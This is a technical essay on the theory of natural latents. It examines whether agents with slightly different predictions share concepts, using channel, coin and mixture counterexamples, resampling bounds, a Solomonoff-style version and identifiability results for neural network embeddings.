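Yet the weights barely affect the quality of the latents. Alice can use X1 as her latent. It mediates exactly, and X1 determines it. Someone who sees only X2 is uncertain about it only because the channel may have output noise. Alice gives this a probability of 2^-50, and it would leave a million bits unknown, so the redundancy error is about 2^-30 bits, or a billionth of a bit. Bob's latent is a constant, which satisfies redundancy exactly. Its mediation error is the mutual information between X1 and X2 under his predictions, again about 2^-50 times a million bits.

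Each latent is thus natural to within a billionth of a bit under the predictions of the agent who uses it. But Alice's latent gives a million bits of information about the observables, and Bob's gives none.

In general, for a channel of N bits and a weight of 2^-M, the divergence is about M bits in each direction, the errors are about N/2^M bits, and the latents differ by N bits. (The post's general statement gives the divergence as 2^-M, but this must be a slip, since the calculation for M = 50 gives 50 bits.) With M = 100 and N = 2^50, the divergence doubles to 100 bits, the errors fall to 2^-50 bits, and the difference between the latents grows to about 10^15 bits. The difference can therefore be exponentially large in the divergence, so replacing "a fixed multiple of ε" with ε² or ε³ would not make the claim true.

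### How a rare failure becomes a likely one

An agent's mediation and redundancy errors are averages over that agent's own probabilities. A latent can fail badly in some circumstance and still have a tiny error if the agent thinks that circumstance is rare enough. Alice's latent fails by a million bits if the channel outputs noise, but she weights this failure by its probability, 2^-50. Bob weights it by almost 1, so under his predictions her latent has a redundancy error of nearly a million bits. His constant latent does just as badly under her predictions, leaving nearly a million bits of dependence unexplained.

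An elementary bound, which is not in the post, shows how much protection a given divergence offers. Suppose Alice's latent can be read from either observable, as f1(X1) or f2(X2). Let p be the probability she gives to the two readings disagreeing, let q be the probability Bob gives to this, and let δ be the divergence D(P_B ‖ P_A). If we discard everything about the observables except whether the readings agree, the divergence cannot increase. Therefore

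δ ≥ q · log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) · log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The right-hand side is q · log₂(1/p), plus a term that cannot be negative, minus the entropy of a yes-or-no question, which is at most 1 bit. Rearranging gives

q ≤ (δ + 1) / log₂(1/p)

If p is zero, the denominator is infinite, so q must be zero too. This is the exact case. In the channel example p is 2^-50 and δ is 50, so the bound is 51/50. This is more than 1, so it excludes nothing, and Bob is free to think a mismatch almost certain. If δ were 10 bits, he could give a mismatch at most 22 per cent, and if δ were 1 bit, at most 4 per cent. (Solving the first inequality exactly for 1 bit gives 2.3 per cent.)

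Alice gains little by becoming more confident, because the bound on Bob's probability of a mismatch depends on p only through its logarithm. By the first inequality, when δ is 1 bit, she would have to give a mismatch a probability of no more than about 2^-108 to be sure that Bob gives it at most 1 per cent.

The redundancy error can be large even when the probability of a mismatch is low, because the latent may hold many bits. Suppose Alice keeps her predictions, and Bob now also favours copying but gives noise a 2 per cent chance. The divergence from his predictions to hers is 0.86 bits, and 0.03 bits in the other direction. But under his predictions, someone who sees only X2 has 20,000 bits of uncertainty about X1 on average. If he instead gives noise a 0.1 per cent chance, the larger divergence falls to 0.04 bits, but the redundancy error is still 1,000 bits.

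### Whether the two agents are close at all

Fifty bits is small next to a million, but it is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads fifty times in a row. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in the post that Alice's and Bob's distributions are intuitively very different. Alice is almost certain that the strings will match, and Bob is almost certain that they won't, so the total variation distance between their distributions is 1 − 2^-49, almost the maximum of 1. The informal version of the theory required only that the agents offer roughly the same odds, but Alice and Bob would each accept a bet on the match at odds that the other finds absurd.

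KL divergence can make such agents look close because it does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that going directly between two points is never longer than going through a third. The divergence from the pure copying hypothesis to Bob's predictions is only 50 bits, because Bob puts a tiny weight on copying rather than none. The divergence from Bob's predictions to pure noise is a billionth of a bit, but the divergence from pure copying to pure noise is a million bits.

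The agents could also settle their disagreement by experiment, since it concerns something they can observe. If the channel either always copies or always outputs noise, part of one transmission is enough. Suppose they compare 80 bits of the input with the corresponding bits of the output, and all of them match. Each match doubles Bob's odds on copying, so he now gives noise a probability of about 2^-30. For the remaining bits, the input string has a redundancy error of about a thousandth of a bit under his predictions, so it is now a good natural latent for him too. If even one bit had failed to match, Alice would have known that the channel does not copy.

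This makes the example much less worrying for agents who can test the hypotheses on which they differ. It helps less when the relevant evidence is far off, as with the coin that Alice and Bob agreed would be fair for its first million flips. An experiment that brings the agents close in total variation distance may also not be enough. After 60 matching bits instead of 80, Bob gives noise a probability of only one in a thousand, but the redundancy error is still about 1,000 bits.

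### Other ways to measure closeness

Requiring a small total variation distance instead of a small KL divergence does not work either, as another version of the channel shows. Suppose Alice is certain of noise, while Bob gives noise a probability of 99 per cent and copying 1 per cent. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.01.

Alice's exact natural latent is again a constant. Bob expects the strings to share about 10,000 bits on average, a hundredth of a million, so any latent that explains all their dependence must hold at least that much. He can use a *copy-or-noise latent*, which is the string if X1 and X2 match and the word "noise" if they don't. Anyone who sees either X1 or X2 knows that the latent is that string or "noise", which leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty. Given the latent, almost no dependence remains between X1 and X2. It is therefore a good natural latent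 for Bob, and it holds about 10,000 bits more than Alice's.

KL divergence is tiny for this pair in one direction and huge in the other. From Alice's predictions to Bob's it is 0.01 bits, because pure noise is hardly any evidence against a 1 per cent chance of copying. From Bob's to Alice's it is about 10,000 bits, because a match would be overwhelming evidence against Alice's predictions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions. It measures how much information one observation gives about which of two equally likely distributions produced it. It is 0.005 bits here and almost 1 bit, its maximum, in the original example. Like total variation distance, it correctly shows that the original agents' predictions are far apart but does not reveal the problem in this example.

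Requiring a small total variation distance and small KL divergences in both directions would rule out both examples. But the last two rows of this table meet all three requirements, if a few bits counts as small, and the amounts of information in the agents' latents still differ by thousands of bits.

| Alice's probability of copying | Bob's probability of copying | Total variation distance | KL from Alice's predictions to Bob's (bits) | KL from Bob's predictions to Alice's (bits) | Bits in Alice's and Bob's natural latents |
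|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2^-50 | 2^-50 | almost 1 | 50 | 50 | 1,000,000 and 0 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0 and 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 10,000 and 20,000 |
| 1 − 2^-50 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 1,000,000 and 980,000 |

The difference in the third row is harmless because both agents can use the copy-or-noise latent and disagree only about how often its value will be a string. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when Alice and Bob gave different odds to the two blocks of numbers, so the block carried 1 bit of information for her and 0.47 bits for him. Agents with the same concept can therefore disagree about how much information it carries, so part of what Wentworth and Lorell originally hoped to prove was too strict.

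The fourth row shows a more serious problem. If Alice uses X1 as her latent and Bob uses the copy-or-noise latent, then under Bob's predictions his latent leaves 20,000 bits of uncertainty about hers. He thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the channel outputs noise, and in that case Alice's latent is a random string and his gives no information about it.

These examples all depend on a small probability multiplied by a large number of bits, which suggests a condition that does protect redundancy. If the total variation distance between the agents is d, Bob's probability q of a mismatch is at most p + d. Someone who guesses Alice's latent from X2 is then wrong with probability q. If the latent has 2^K possible values, its redundancy error under Bob's predictions is at most

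h(q) + q · K

where h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability q. The first term covers the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong, and the second covers the uncertainty about the right value if it is.

Suppose p is negligible and d is 0.01. A one-bit latent then has a redundancy error of less than 0.1 bits for Bob. A 20-bit latent, such as a temperature recorded to six digits, has an error of at most 0.28 bits. For a million-bit latent the bound is about 10,000 bits, and d would have to be about 10^-8 to bring it down to 0.01 bits. Standard continuity bounds for entropy similarly limit the change in the mediation error, but they depend on the number of bits in the observables instead of the latent. This guarantee is weaker because a chunk of gas has far more possible states than its temperature has values.

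The number of bits also distinguishes this problem from the fragility of exact natural latents, although *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* treats the two as essentially the same. When a random bit replaces a copied bit one time in a hundred, the common part disappears, but the original bit remains an approximate natural latent with an error of 0.045 bits. If a random string replaces a copied string of a million bits just as often, the original string has an error of about 10,000 bits. The exact formulas for Gaussian observables don't help either, because a mixture of two different Gaussian distributions is generally not Gaussian. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* notes that Gaussian methods cannot handle this kind of case.

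### Is the fragility a defect?

Several readers of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that natural latents ought to survive a disagreement like Alice and Bob's. One of them imagined two rival theories for predicting human brain activity. A short paper about an experiment could decide between them, and researchers who read it would reorganise their concepts, although the paper contains far less information than a brain. The reader also argued that there is no fixed relation between the size of a system and the size of an update that changes how we think about it. A researcher might work through the experiment, repeat it from the raw data, or skim the abstract and trust the authors. These involve very different numbers of bits, but each could lead to the same change of mind.

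Another reader expected something like a phase change, where a small shift in conditions changes which variables are useful. For instance, a slight drop in temperature near the freezing point turns water into ice, and it then becomes useful to know how the crystals are oriented. This reader would be more comfortable if such points were rare.

In the channel example, the input string is natural to within 0.01 bits only for agents who are within about 10^-8 of certainty that the channel copies. A constant is that accurate only for agents who are equally sure that it doesn't. Nearly all possible probabilities of copying lie between these extremes, where neither latent is that accurate. The range looks narrower when measured in evidence, since about 53 bits are enough to take an agent from one end to the other.

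A third reader was more concerned, because one purpose of natural latents is to identify which concept a person means when talking to an AI system. Agreeing on the observables, which are public, would be easier than comparing predictive distributions, which are private and may be very complicated. The counterexample shows that agreeing on the observables may not be enough, even when the distributions are only 50 bits apart. The reader who had raised the brain example replied that Alice and Bob "legitimately live in very epistemically different worlds", and that AI systems trained on slightly different data, or an AI system and a person, probably do not differ in this way. This is plausible, but it is a guess. The fourth row of the table shows that much milder disagreements can also cause problems if a latent holds enough bits.

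Wentworth and Lorell considered whether the problem was their use of KL divergence. They were reluctant to give it up because they want to connect natural latents to thermodynamics, which requires information-theoretic bounds that hold for all distributions. They had more general doubts in 2025, after Harwood and Gillen found the flaw in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which was part of the attempt to show that the noise in a natural latent can always be removed. In the discussion of that post, Wentworth and Lorell raised the possibility that KL divergence "isn't really the right error metric for latents", and they looked for a replacement that obeys the triangle inequality. Those doubts concerned the errors within a single agent's model, not the comparison of two agents' predictions.

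The reader with the brain example suggested comparing what the agents would do. People want good concepts so they can control the world as well as predict it, which means two distributions should count as close if they lead to similar actions. Such a measure would have to account for what each agent expects to happen when it intervenes. It would put the original Alice and Bob far apart, since she would pay to send a message through the channel and he would not. But nobody in the discussion worked out a definition, and it is unclear how such a measure would relate to errors measured in bits.

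The most useful reply was that a sensible agent would never look for a single natural latent over such a mixture. People torn between two incompatible hypotheses usually keep both sets of concepts and try to work out which one applies, rather than blending them. Averaging the hypotheses is fine for setting odds, but anyone who has to act needs to choose between them or plan for both.

The copy-or-noise latent is a simple way of doing this. It records which hypothesis is right and then gives the natural latent for that hypothesis. In the original example, for both Alice and Bob, someone who sees either string has only about 5 × 10^-14 bits of uncertainty about this latent, and the mediation error is even smaller. These errors are about 20,000 times smaller than those of the latents the agents started with. If each agent looked for the most accurate natural latent instead of settling for a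 good one, Alice would discard the input string, Bob would discard his constant, and they could both adopt the same function of the observables. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) develops a related idea into a theorem.

However, this does not restore Alice's guarantee. She wants her latent to be a function of any latent that explains the dependence in Bob's model, but Bob may settle for a constant because its error is only a billionth of a bit. If the channel then turns out to copy, he will have no latent that corresponds to the string. An agent also has to know which hypotheses to keep apart. Alice can do this if her remaining 2^-50 probability belongs to a specific alternative, but not if it covers everything she hasn't thought of.

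The 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell still assumes that the agents' predictions about the observables are exactly equal. When it came out that September, a reader pointed out how powerful a version that allowed small differences would be. If a far more intelligent agent predicted some part of the world only slightly better than people do, its latents for that part would still have to contain people's latents. The authors confirmed that their result lacked this robustness in general, though they thought there were ways around the problem. They also expected it to arise when agents who start with equal predictions later learn different things.

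## Latents that tolerate disagreement between priors

The channel example rules out any theorem covering every pair of natural latents that agents with nearby predictions might use, but it does not rule out theorems about latents chosen more carefully. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) calls the tiny mixtures problem the "main remaining loophole" in the case for natural latents. Attempts to close it make the agents build their latents by a standard recipe, require a latent to remain natural when the weights of the hypotheses change, or replace agreement about predictions with agreement about data.

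### Redrawing each observable

Alice can build a latent from her predictions alone. She redraws each observable from her predictive distribution for it, given the actual values of all the others. The new values together form the latent X′. Suppose the observables are three batches of 500 rolls of a die of unknown bias. To redraw the first batch, she draws a bias from her posterior given the other 1,000 rolls and simulates 500 rolls with it. She does the same for the second and third batches, drawing a new bias each time.

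The reason this works is clearest when Alice has an exact natural latent. She can determine its value from the other observables, and X1 depends on them only through that value. The redrawn X1 therefore has the same latent value as the real one, but its other details are new. As a result, X′ contains only the natural latent and some noise.

For approximate latents, Wentworth and Lorell proved that X′ is *competitively optimal*, meaning that no other latent can do better by more than a fixed factor. Suppose some latent over three observables has a mediation error of ε_med and a redundancy error of ε_red, so that once we know any one observable, the others add at most ε_red bits about the latent. Then X′ has a redundancy error of at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red, and this bound also limits its mediation error.

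The proof starts from the fact that X1 reveals nearly everything that the data reveal about the good latent. X2 and X3 are therefore nearly independent given X1. The redrawn X3 has the same joint distribution with X1 and X2 as the real X3 does, so X2 also adds almost no information about the redrawn X3 given X1. It follows that no single observable adds much information about X′ when we know the rest. Because the good latent mediates, it captures nearly all the information X′ carries about the data. Each observable reveals the good latent almost as well as all of them together do, so it also reveals that information.

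They tested the recipe on 24 noisy measurements of a hidden number, with noise half the typical size of the number. The redundancy error was 2.14 bits for the hidden number itself and 2.13 bits for X′. By the theorem, no latent over these 24 measurements can have both errors below about 0.13 bits. So even if X′ does poorly, Alice learns that she can stop looking for a much better latent.

The proof needs at least three observables. Wentworth and Lorell expected the result to extend to two, but the channel is a counterexample, at least when KL divergence measures the errors. If Bob gives noise a probability of 2 per cent, he copies the actual output 98 per cent of the time when he redraws the input. When the channel outputs noise, his X′ therefore usually contains two unrelated strings, and someone who sees only the input is missing a million bits. The average redundancy error of X′ is about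 19,600 bits. The copy-or-noise latent, which is the message if input and output match and the label "noise" otherwise, has an error of 0.14 bits. The ratio between the two errors grows without limit as the strings get longer.

*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* made a related claim about redrawing an existing latent from X1 alone when there are two observables, and that claim failed too. Lorell later proved a version that measures errors by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Redrawing the latent makes one redundancy error zero and leaves every other error at no more than five times the sum of the original errors. That measure counts any failure as at most one bit, so a 2 per cent chance of losing a million bits adds at most 0.02 bits to the error. Whether this version solves the problem depends on how much rare, large losses matter.

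Adding a third observable removes the difficulty. Suppose a second receiver gets its own output, which matches the input if the channel copies and is independent of everything else if the channel is noise. Bob can now compare the two outputs when he redraws the input. If they match, he is practically certain that the channel copies, and his X′ consists of copies of the message. If they don't, he knows that it doesn't copy, and his X′ consists of fresh random strings. This X′ is the copy-or-noise latent with some irrelevant noise added, and Bob can construct it without having thought of that latent beforehand.

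### How closely two agents' redrawn latents match

If Alice and Bob both follow the recipe, their latents can differ only because their predictions do. An addendum of July 2024 to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a bound on the difference. Let δ be the divergence D(P_B ‖ P_A) between their predictions about all n observables, and let δ₋ᵢ be the divergence between their predictions about all of them except Xᵢ. By the chain rule, δ − δ₋ᵢ is the average divergence between Bob's and Alice's distributions for Xᵢ once they know the rest, and those are the distributions from which they redraw it. Each observable gets its own independent draw, so the contributions add up:

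difference between the redrawing rules = Σᵢ (δ − δ₋ᵢ) ≤ n · δ

The channel example shows that a result of this kind does not hold for natural latents in general. This result has no exceptions for tiny mixtures, but the factor n makes it weak when there are many observables, and the addendum calls the bound mediocre.

The exact expression in the middle is more informative than the bound. It counts only the disagreement that disappears when we leave out one observable. If Alice and Bob disagree about something that the remaining observables would reveal, δ₋ᵢ is about as large as δ, so the disagreement adds almost nothing to the expression.

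| Disagreement | n | δ (bits) | Bound n · δ (bits) | Actual difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of numbers, 90/10 against 50/50 | 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Dana against Alice on equal numbers within a block | 2 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Channel with one output | 2 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Channel with two outputs | 3 | 50 | 150 | almost 0 |
| 1,000 coins, "the number of heads is even" against "independent" | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

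In the first row, both agents redraw a number uniformly from its block, so their disagreement about how common the blocks are doesn't matter. In the last row, one agent thinks that 1,000 fair coins are independent, and the other is certain that an even number of them will land heads. Their predictions differ by only one bit of evidence. But when a coin is redrawn given the other 999, the first agent thinks it is equally likely to be heads or tails and the second is certain of the result, so each of the 1,000 redraws adds a full bit.

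The coin example shows that the factor n can't be improved much without a further assumption, contrary to the expectation in the addendum. It is enough to assume that the agents share an exact natural latent. The difference between their rules is then just their disagreement about how each observable behaves given the latent. This disagreement is one part of δ, so the total is at most δ, however many observables there are. If the agents don't share an exact natural latent, they can merge the observables into three groups. This leaves δ unchanged, and three groups are enough for the optimality theorem.

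With three groups and predictions within 0.01 bits of each other, the rules differ by at most 0.03 bits. By a standard inequality, the total variation distance between them is at most about 0.1 on average, so the two agents could arrange to draw the same X′ at least about nine times in ten. With 1,000 separate observables, the bound would be 10 bits, which guarantees almost no agreement between their draws.

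In the original channel example, the redrawn latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they give Alice and Bob. But the post points out that Alice and Bob disagree by only about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the data. When the two redrawn strings match, both agents conclude that the input and output were that string. They disagree when the strings differ. Bob expects this and learns nothing from it, whereas Alice concludes that at least one of the strings is a true copy.

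The bound limits the damage to a multiple of the original disagreement. That disagreement is large in practical terms here, so the damage is also large.

X′ is also awkward to use for communication, because it contains a lot of noise and two agents with identical rules will generally draw different values. For a gas, each agent would draw a different imaginary set of molecules at the same temperature. They would still have to extract the temperature before they could talk about it.

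### Latents that survive a change of weights

Two agents often consider the same hypotheses and disagree only about their weights. Evidence changes the weights but not what each hypothesis predicts. A latent that stays natural whatever the weights are would therefore be natural for both agents, and would remain so as they learn. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, posted in August 2024, examines the conditions such a latent must satisfy under each hypothesis alone.

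Let the mixture give hypothesis j the weight αⱼ, and let Λ be a latent that follows from the observables by one fixed rule. Write W for the hypothesis that is actually right. If someone tells an observer what W is, the observer's average uncertainty about Λ cannot go up. So

H(Λ | X1) ≥ H(Λ | X1, W) = Σⱼ αⱼ · Hⱼ(Λ | X1)

where Hⱼ is the uncertainty under hypothesis j. None of the terms in the sum is negative, so each one is at most the whole, and

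redundancy error under hypothesis j ≤ redundancy error under the mixture / αⱼ

If the latent is natural over a range of weights, one can bound the redundancy error under each hypothesis using the largest weight that hypothesis has in the range. With two hypotheses and weights from 10 to 90 per cent, the error under either hypothesis is at most about 1.1 times the largest redundancy error in that range.

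In the channel example, dividing Alice's tiny redundancy error by the weight her prior gives to noise, 2^-50, gives a million bits, which is exactly her latent's error under noise. A small error under her prior guarantees a small error under a hypothesis only if it is small compared with that hypothesis's weight. If Alice's prior gives Bob's predictions a weight of one in a hundred, and her latent has an error of 0.0001 bits, its error for Bob is at most 0.01 bits.

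Mediation is harder to carry over, because mixing hypotheses can cancel the dependence present under each one. Consider two fair bits that always match under one hypothesis and never match under another. With equal weights, the bits are independent and a constant is an exact natural latent. Under either hypothesis alone, the constant leaves one bit of dependence unexplained. Testing the constant across a moderate range of weights doesn't help much, because its mediation error never exceeds 0.03 bits for weights between 40 and 60 per cent.

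If the latent is natural to within ε bits at every weight from 0 to 1, it is natural to within ε bits under each hypothesis, because a weight of 1 is that hypothesis alone. The post describes this requirement as too strong and offers an alternative that uses a single mixture. It concludes that if the errors are small at that mixture and their rate of change with the weights is zero, the mediation error under each hypothesis is at most the mixture's error divided by that hypothesis's weight.

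That version is wrong as stated. The two bits satisfy its conditions at equal weights, where the error is zero and, because zero is the lowest possible error, its rate of change is also zero. It would then follow that the constant mediates under each hypothesis, which it doesn't. The mistake is a step that treats an average over one hypothesis's probabilities as an average over another's.

An elementary argument gives a correct bound for a single mixture. Telling someone which hypothesis is right can reveal hidden dependence, but no more of it than the latent left uncertain about the hypothesis:

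Σⱼ αⱼ · Iⱼ(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(W | Λ)

If the latent records which hypothesis is right, the last term is zero, and mediation carries over just as redundancy does. The constant latent contains no information about whether the bits match, so its last term is a full bit. Exact mediation is also easier to test than the post suggests. With two hypotheses and observables that take finitely many values, independence is a set of quadratic equations in the weight. A quadratic with three solutions is zero everywhere, so a latent that mediates exactly at three different weights mediates exactly at every weight.

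One reader of the post translated the theorem into a finance example, which an author approved. A trading firm predicts the closing prices of the 500 stocks in an index by averaging several models. It finds that some "market factors" explain the dependence between the stocks, and that it can estimate these factors equally well from the odd-numbered or the even-numbered stocks in an alphabetical list. If this stays true however the firm weights its models, then every model takes market factors into account. It would not stay true if one of the models drew each price at random.

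The same reader asked what happens if one model explains the prices by the average rise of the whole market and another by the average rise of each sector. The theorem doesn't combine different latents. But if the firm rounds the sector averages coarsely enough, they could probably serve as the latent in both models, because in the first model all sectors share one average and repeating it adds no information.

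The question behind the theorem is what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. If the observables are patches of one picture, a latent that is natural for every mix of car and apple pictures has to record the kind of object as well as its colour. In an even mix, two patches of the same picture either both come from a car or both come from an apple, and colour doesn't explain that. One reader took the theorem to mean that the latent would be colour alone, which isn't quite right in this case.

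### One function for both agents of the channel

The copy-or-noise latent also records which hypothesis is right. Its redundancy error is the entropy of whether the strings match, which is at most one bit, and its mediation error is negligible at every weight.

| Probability of noise | Redundancy error (bits) | Information in the latent (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-50 (Alice) | 5 × 10^-14 | 1,000,000 |
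| 2 per cent | 0.14 | 980,000 |
| 50 per cent | 1 | 500,001 |
| 98 per cent | 0.14 | 20,000 |
| 1 − 2^-50 (Bob) | 5 × 10^-14 | 10^-9 |

Alice and Bob can use the same function even if they disagree completely about how much it will tell them. Whenever its value isn't "noise", Bob will interpret it exactly as Alice does. While an agent moves from Bob's opinion to Alice's, the latent may be off by up to one bit, but the agent never needs to replace it. The post on tiny mixtures suggested adding robustness to updates as a third requirement for natural latents, and the copy-or-noise latent would meet it here.

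The construction generalises to a list of hypotheses, provided each has its own natural latent and the observables together determine which hypothesis is right. The combined latent consists of the right hypothesis and that hypothesis's latent. Whatever weights an agent gives the hypotheses, the combined latent's mediation error is the weighted average of the errors under the separate hypotheses. Its redundancy error for X1 is the corresponding average plus H(W | X1), the agent's uncertainty about the hypothesis W after seeing X1.

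So the penalty for sharing a function is at most the number of bits needed to identify the correct hypothesis. For a thousand equally likely hypotheses, this is about 10 bits, which is negligible for a message of a million bits but too much for a temperature that holds only 20.

Suppose the agents apply the construction to a coin and treat each possible bias as a separate hypothesis. The flips are independent under every hypothesis, so each hypothesis's own latent is a constant. The combined latent is then just the hypothesis label, which is the bias, and its redundancy error is the uncertainty about the bias that remains after one batch of flips. The agents therefore gain nothing from the construction. They also need the same list of hypotheses, and drawing up that list is a large part of agreeing on a prior.

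### The same data instead of the same predictions

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* raises the possibility that Alice and Bob should both look for latents that are natural under the true distribution of their environment, rather than compare their predictions with each other. If they succeeded, the translation theorem would apply whatever their priors were. Neither of them can observe that distribution, but they can observe data, and Wentworth and Lorell used description lengths to develop a version of the theory that works on the data directly.

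It concerns Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that use the universal prior described earlier, with weights set by program length. A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, so two inductors with different universal machines have different priors. But the difference is bounded. If a c-bit program lets Bob's machine run anything written for Alice's, then the shortest program for any string is at most c bits longer on Bob's machine than on Alice's.

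Let the data be strings x1, …, xn, and let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The two conditions become requirements on compression:

- Λ is a mediator to within ε bits if Λ, together with a private string for each xᵢ, is within ε bits of the shortest description of all the data in which the machine computes each xᵢ from Λ and its own private string.
- R is a redund to within ε′ bits if, for every i, R together with a private string is within ε′ bits of the shortest description of xᵢ alone.

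A description of all the data that is as short as possible can't store shared information twice, so that information has to be in Λ. A description that is as short as possible for every single string has no room in R for anything that some string doesn't need. The theorem is that a short program can compute R from Λ:

K(R | Λ) ≤ O( ε + ε′ + log K(x1, …, xn) )

where O means "at most a fixed multiple of". The proof first shows that the strings have little in common once one knows Λ, and that a short program computes R from any one string. From there it follows the same route as Theorem 1. The logarithm pays for bookkeeping, such as telling a program how long its inputs are. If Alice and Bob each have a latent that meets both conditions, short programs translate in both directions.

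In one example of such data, each xᵢ consists of the same 10,000 random bits followed by 50,000 random bits of its own. The shared string is then a natural latent. One reader regretted that the original account contained no proof that such latents exist, and suggested a more general construction in which a single program is run on different random inputs.

Wentworth and Lorell state the theorem for two inductors with the same machine and note that the extra bits needed to simulate one machine on another can be added to the errors. Suppose a description is within ε bits of the shortest on Alice's machine. It may need up to c more bits on Bob's machine, and the shortest description on his machine may be up to c′ bits shorter than the shortest on hers, where c′ is the number of bits her machine needs to simulate his. The description is thus within ε + c + c′ bits of the shortest for Bob. If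 each simulation takes 1,000 bits, the difference in priors adds 2,000 bits to an error. The theorem can still be useful for latents that hold millions of bits, but it guarantees nothing about a latent of 1,000 bits.

This changes the outcome in the channel example. Suppose the channel transmits a message correctly, and Alice and Bob have both seen the input and the output. Their opposite opinions about the channel amount to 50 bits of description length in each direction, so the message is a natural latent for both of them to within about 100 bits. Bob can no longer use a constant as his latent, because describing the two strings separately would take a million extra bits. The conditions now apply to the strings that actually occurred, so he can't discount that failure as improbable.

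But the logarithmic error term is too large for most of the examples that motivated the theory. The best description of 1,000 flips uses about 5 bits for the coin's bias, and for two such batches the logarithm alone is about 11 bits. A chunk of gas might take 10^24 bits to describe, so the logarithm is 80 bits, while a temperature recorded to six digits takes only 20. In both cases the permitted error is larger than the latent. This form of the theorem is therefore useful mainly for rich structures that recur in the data, rather than for single parameters.

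Wentworth and Lorell set their example in a bar. A customer who doesn't know the local drinks points at someone's glass and asks for one of those. If the customer sorts drinks by colour and the bartender by strength, the customer may point at a blue drink and get a pink one that is just as strong. They can't exchange enough examples to learn each other's categories from scratch.

The customer and the bartender can coordinate if both look for a grouping in which drinks of the same kind have a natural latent in common and drinks of different kinds share no information. If such a grouping exists, it is unique. They can find it by linking every pair of drinks that share information and taking the connected groups, much as one finds the common part of two observables. Within each group, a short program can compute either person's latent from the other's. When the bartender makes a new drink from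 his latent and some fresh random detail, the drink also fits the customer's latent.

Both inductors must have seen the same drinks and already divided what they see into individual drinks, which Wentworth and Lorell admit is a drastic simplification. They must also set aside the same background knowledge, such as the fact that all drinks are liquids in containers. Otherwise every pair of drinks would share information, and everything in the bar would be a single kind. Even then, two drinks that share fewer bits than the machine constant may look related to one inductor and unrelated to the other.

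In the discussion of the 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell, a reader imagined a person and an AI system that start with the same predictions about some future observables. The person sends the system to learn about those observables, and later recovers a redund they care about from the system's latents without seeing the data. Wentworth agreed in general, and cited the Solomonoff version as a partial way around the theorem's lack of robustness when predictions aren't equal. Another reader asked how that could help, since both agents in the Solomonoff version definitely observe the same data. An agent may condition on extra knowledge, but the length of that knowledge then counts toward the errors.

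The objection seems right for the case under discussion. The Solomonoff theorem assumes equal data instead of equal predictions, and the person in the story has not seen what the AI system saw. If the system has gathered a billion bits that the person lacks, and they matter to its latents, the permitted error may grow by as much as a billion bits. Wentworth's claim holds up better for agents who share their evidence and differ only in their priors, since the added error is then a constant that doesn't grow with the data.

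The bar example goes slightly beyond shared data, because the customer has never seen the drink he is served. But the drink fits the customer's latent only because the bartender used his own latent to make it. If a stranger mixed the drink, the customer couldn't use the theorem to predict what he would get.

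## Comparable results: identifiability, condensation and trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell let Bob build his model however he likes, as long as his latent explains the dependence between the observables, so Alice needs redundancy before she can be sure that her latent translates. *Identifiability theory*, a branch of statistics, instead assumes that both models have the same mathematical form and studies how far their predictions then determine their latents. For example, a latent is identifiable up to rotation if any two models of that form with the same predictions have latents that differ only by a rotation. The results are less general because of this restriction. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Modulation Models* that most such guarantees apply only to one kind of model, each with its own analysis.

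### Networks that make equal predictions

Many neural networks, including GPT-2 and ordinary image classifiers, compute their predictions from the same formula. The network turns an input x, such as a picture or the start of a sentence, into a list of M numbers f(x), called the *embedding*. It also has a list of M numbers g(y) for each possible label or next word y. Its prediction is

P(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y′) )

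where the sum runs over all labels y′, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity*, start from a known theorem about these networks. Suppose two of them give every label the same probability for every input, and their embeddings and label vectors spread across all M dimensions. Then each network's embedding is an invertible linear transformation of the other's. To see why, fix a reference label y0. The formula gives

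log [ P(y | x) / P(y0 | x) ] = f(x) · ( g(y) − g(y0) )

The two networks make the same predictions, so the left-hand side is the same for both. M suitably chosen labels therefore give M linear equations relating f(x) to the other network's embedding, and solving them gives the transformation.

If X1 is the input and X2 the label, the embedding is a mediator, because the input affects the prediction only through f(x). It is usually not a redund, since you can't tell from the label "truck" which picture of a truck the network was given. The translation theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that Alice's embedding will translate. If Bob could use any mediator, he might choose the label, which would not determine her embedding. Her embedding translates here only because his network has the same form as hers, a kind of constraint that Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't include.

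Some identifiability results do need a condition like redundancy. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) assumes that text comes from hidden concepts and that the context almost determines them. If the possible next words are varied enough, a language model's representation is then a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts. The condition on the context is half of the entropy version of redundancy. The result doesn't need the other half, which would require the next word to determine the concepts too.

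### Nearly equal predictions, unrelated embeddings

The linear theorem fails when predictions are only nearly equal. In Nielsen and colleagues' construction, each label has a vector of length ρ, and the embeddings of its pictures cluster around the direction of that vector. They build a second network by permuting the label vectors and moving each cluster with its label, so the truck cluster, for example, has different neighbours. As ρ grows, the embeddings stay fixed, but both networks become more confident of the same label for each picture. The KL divergence between their predictions therefore goes to zero, while the embeddings get no closer to being linearly related.

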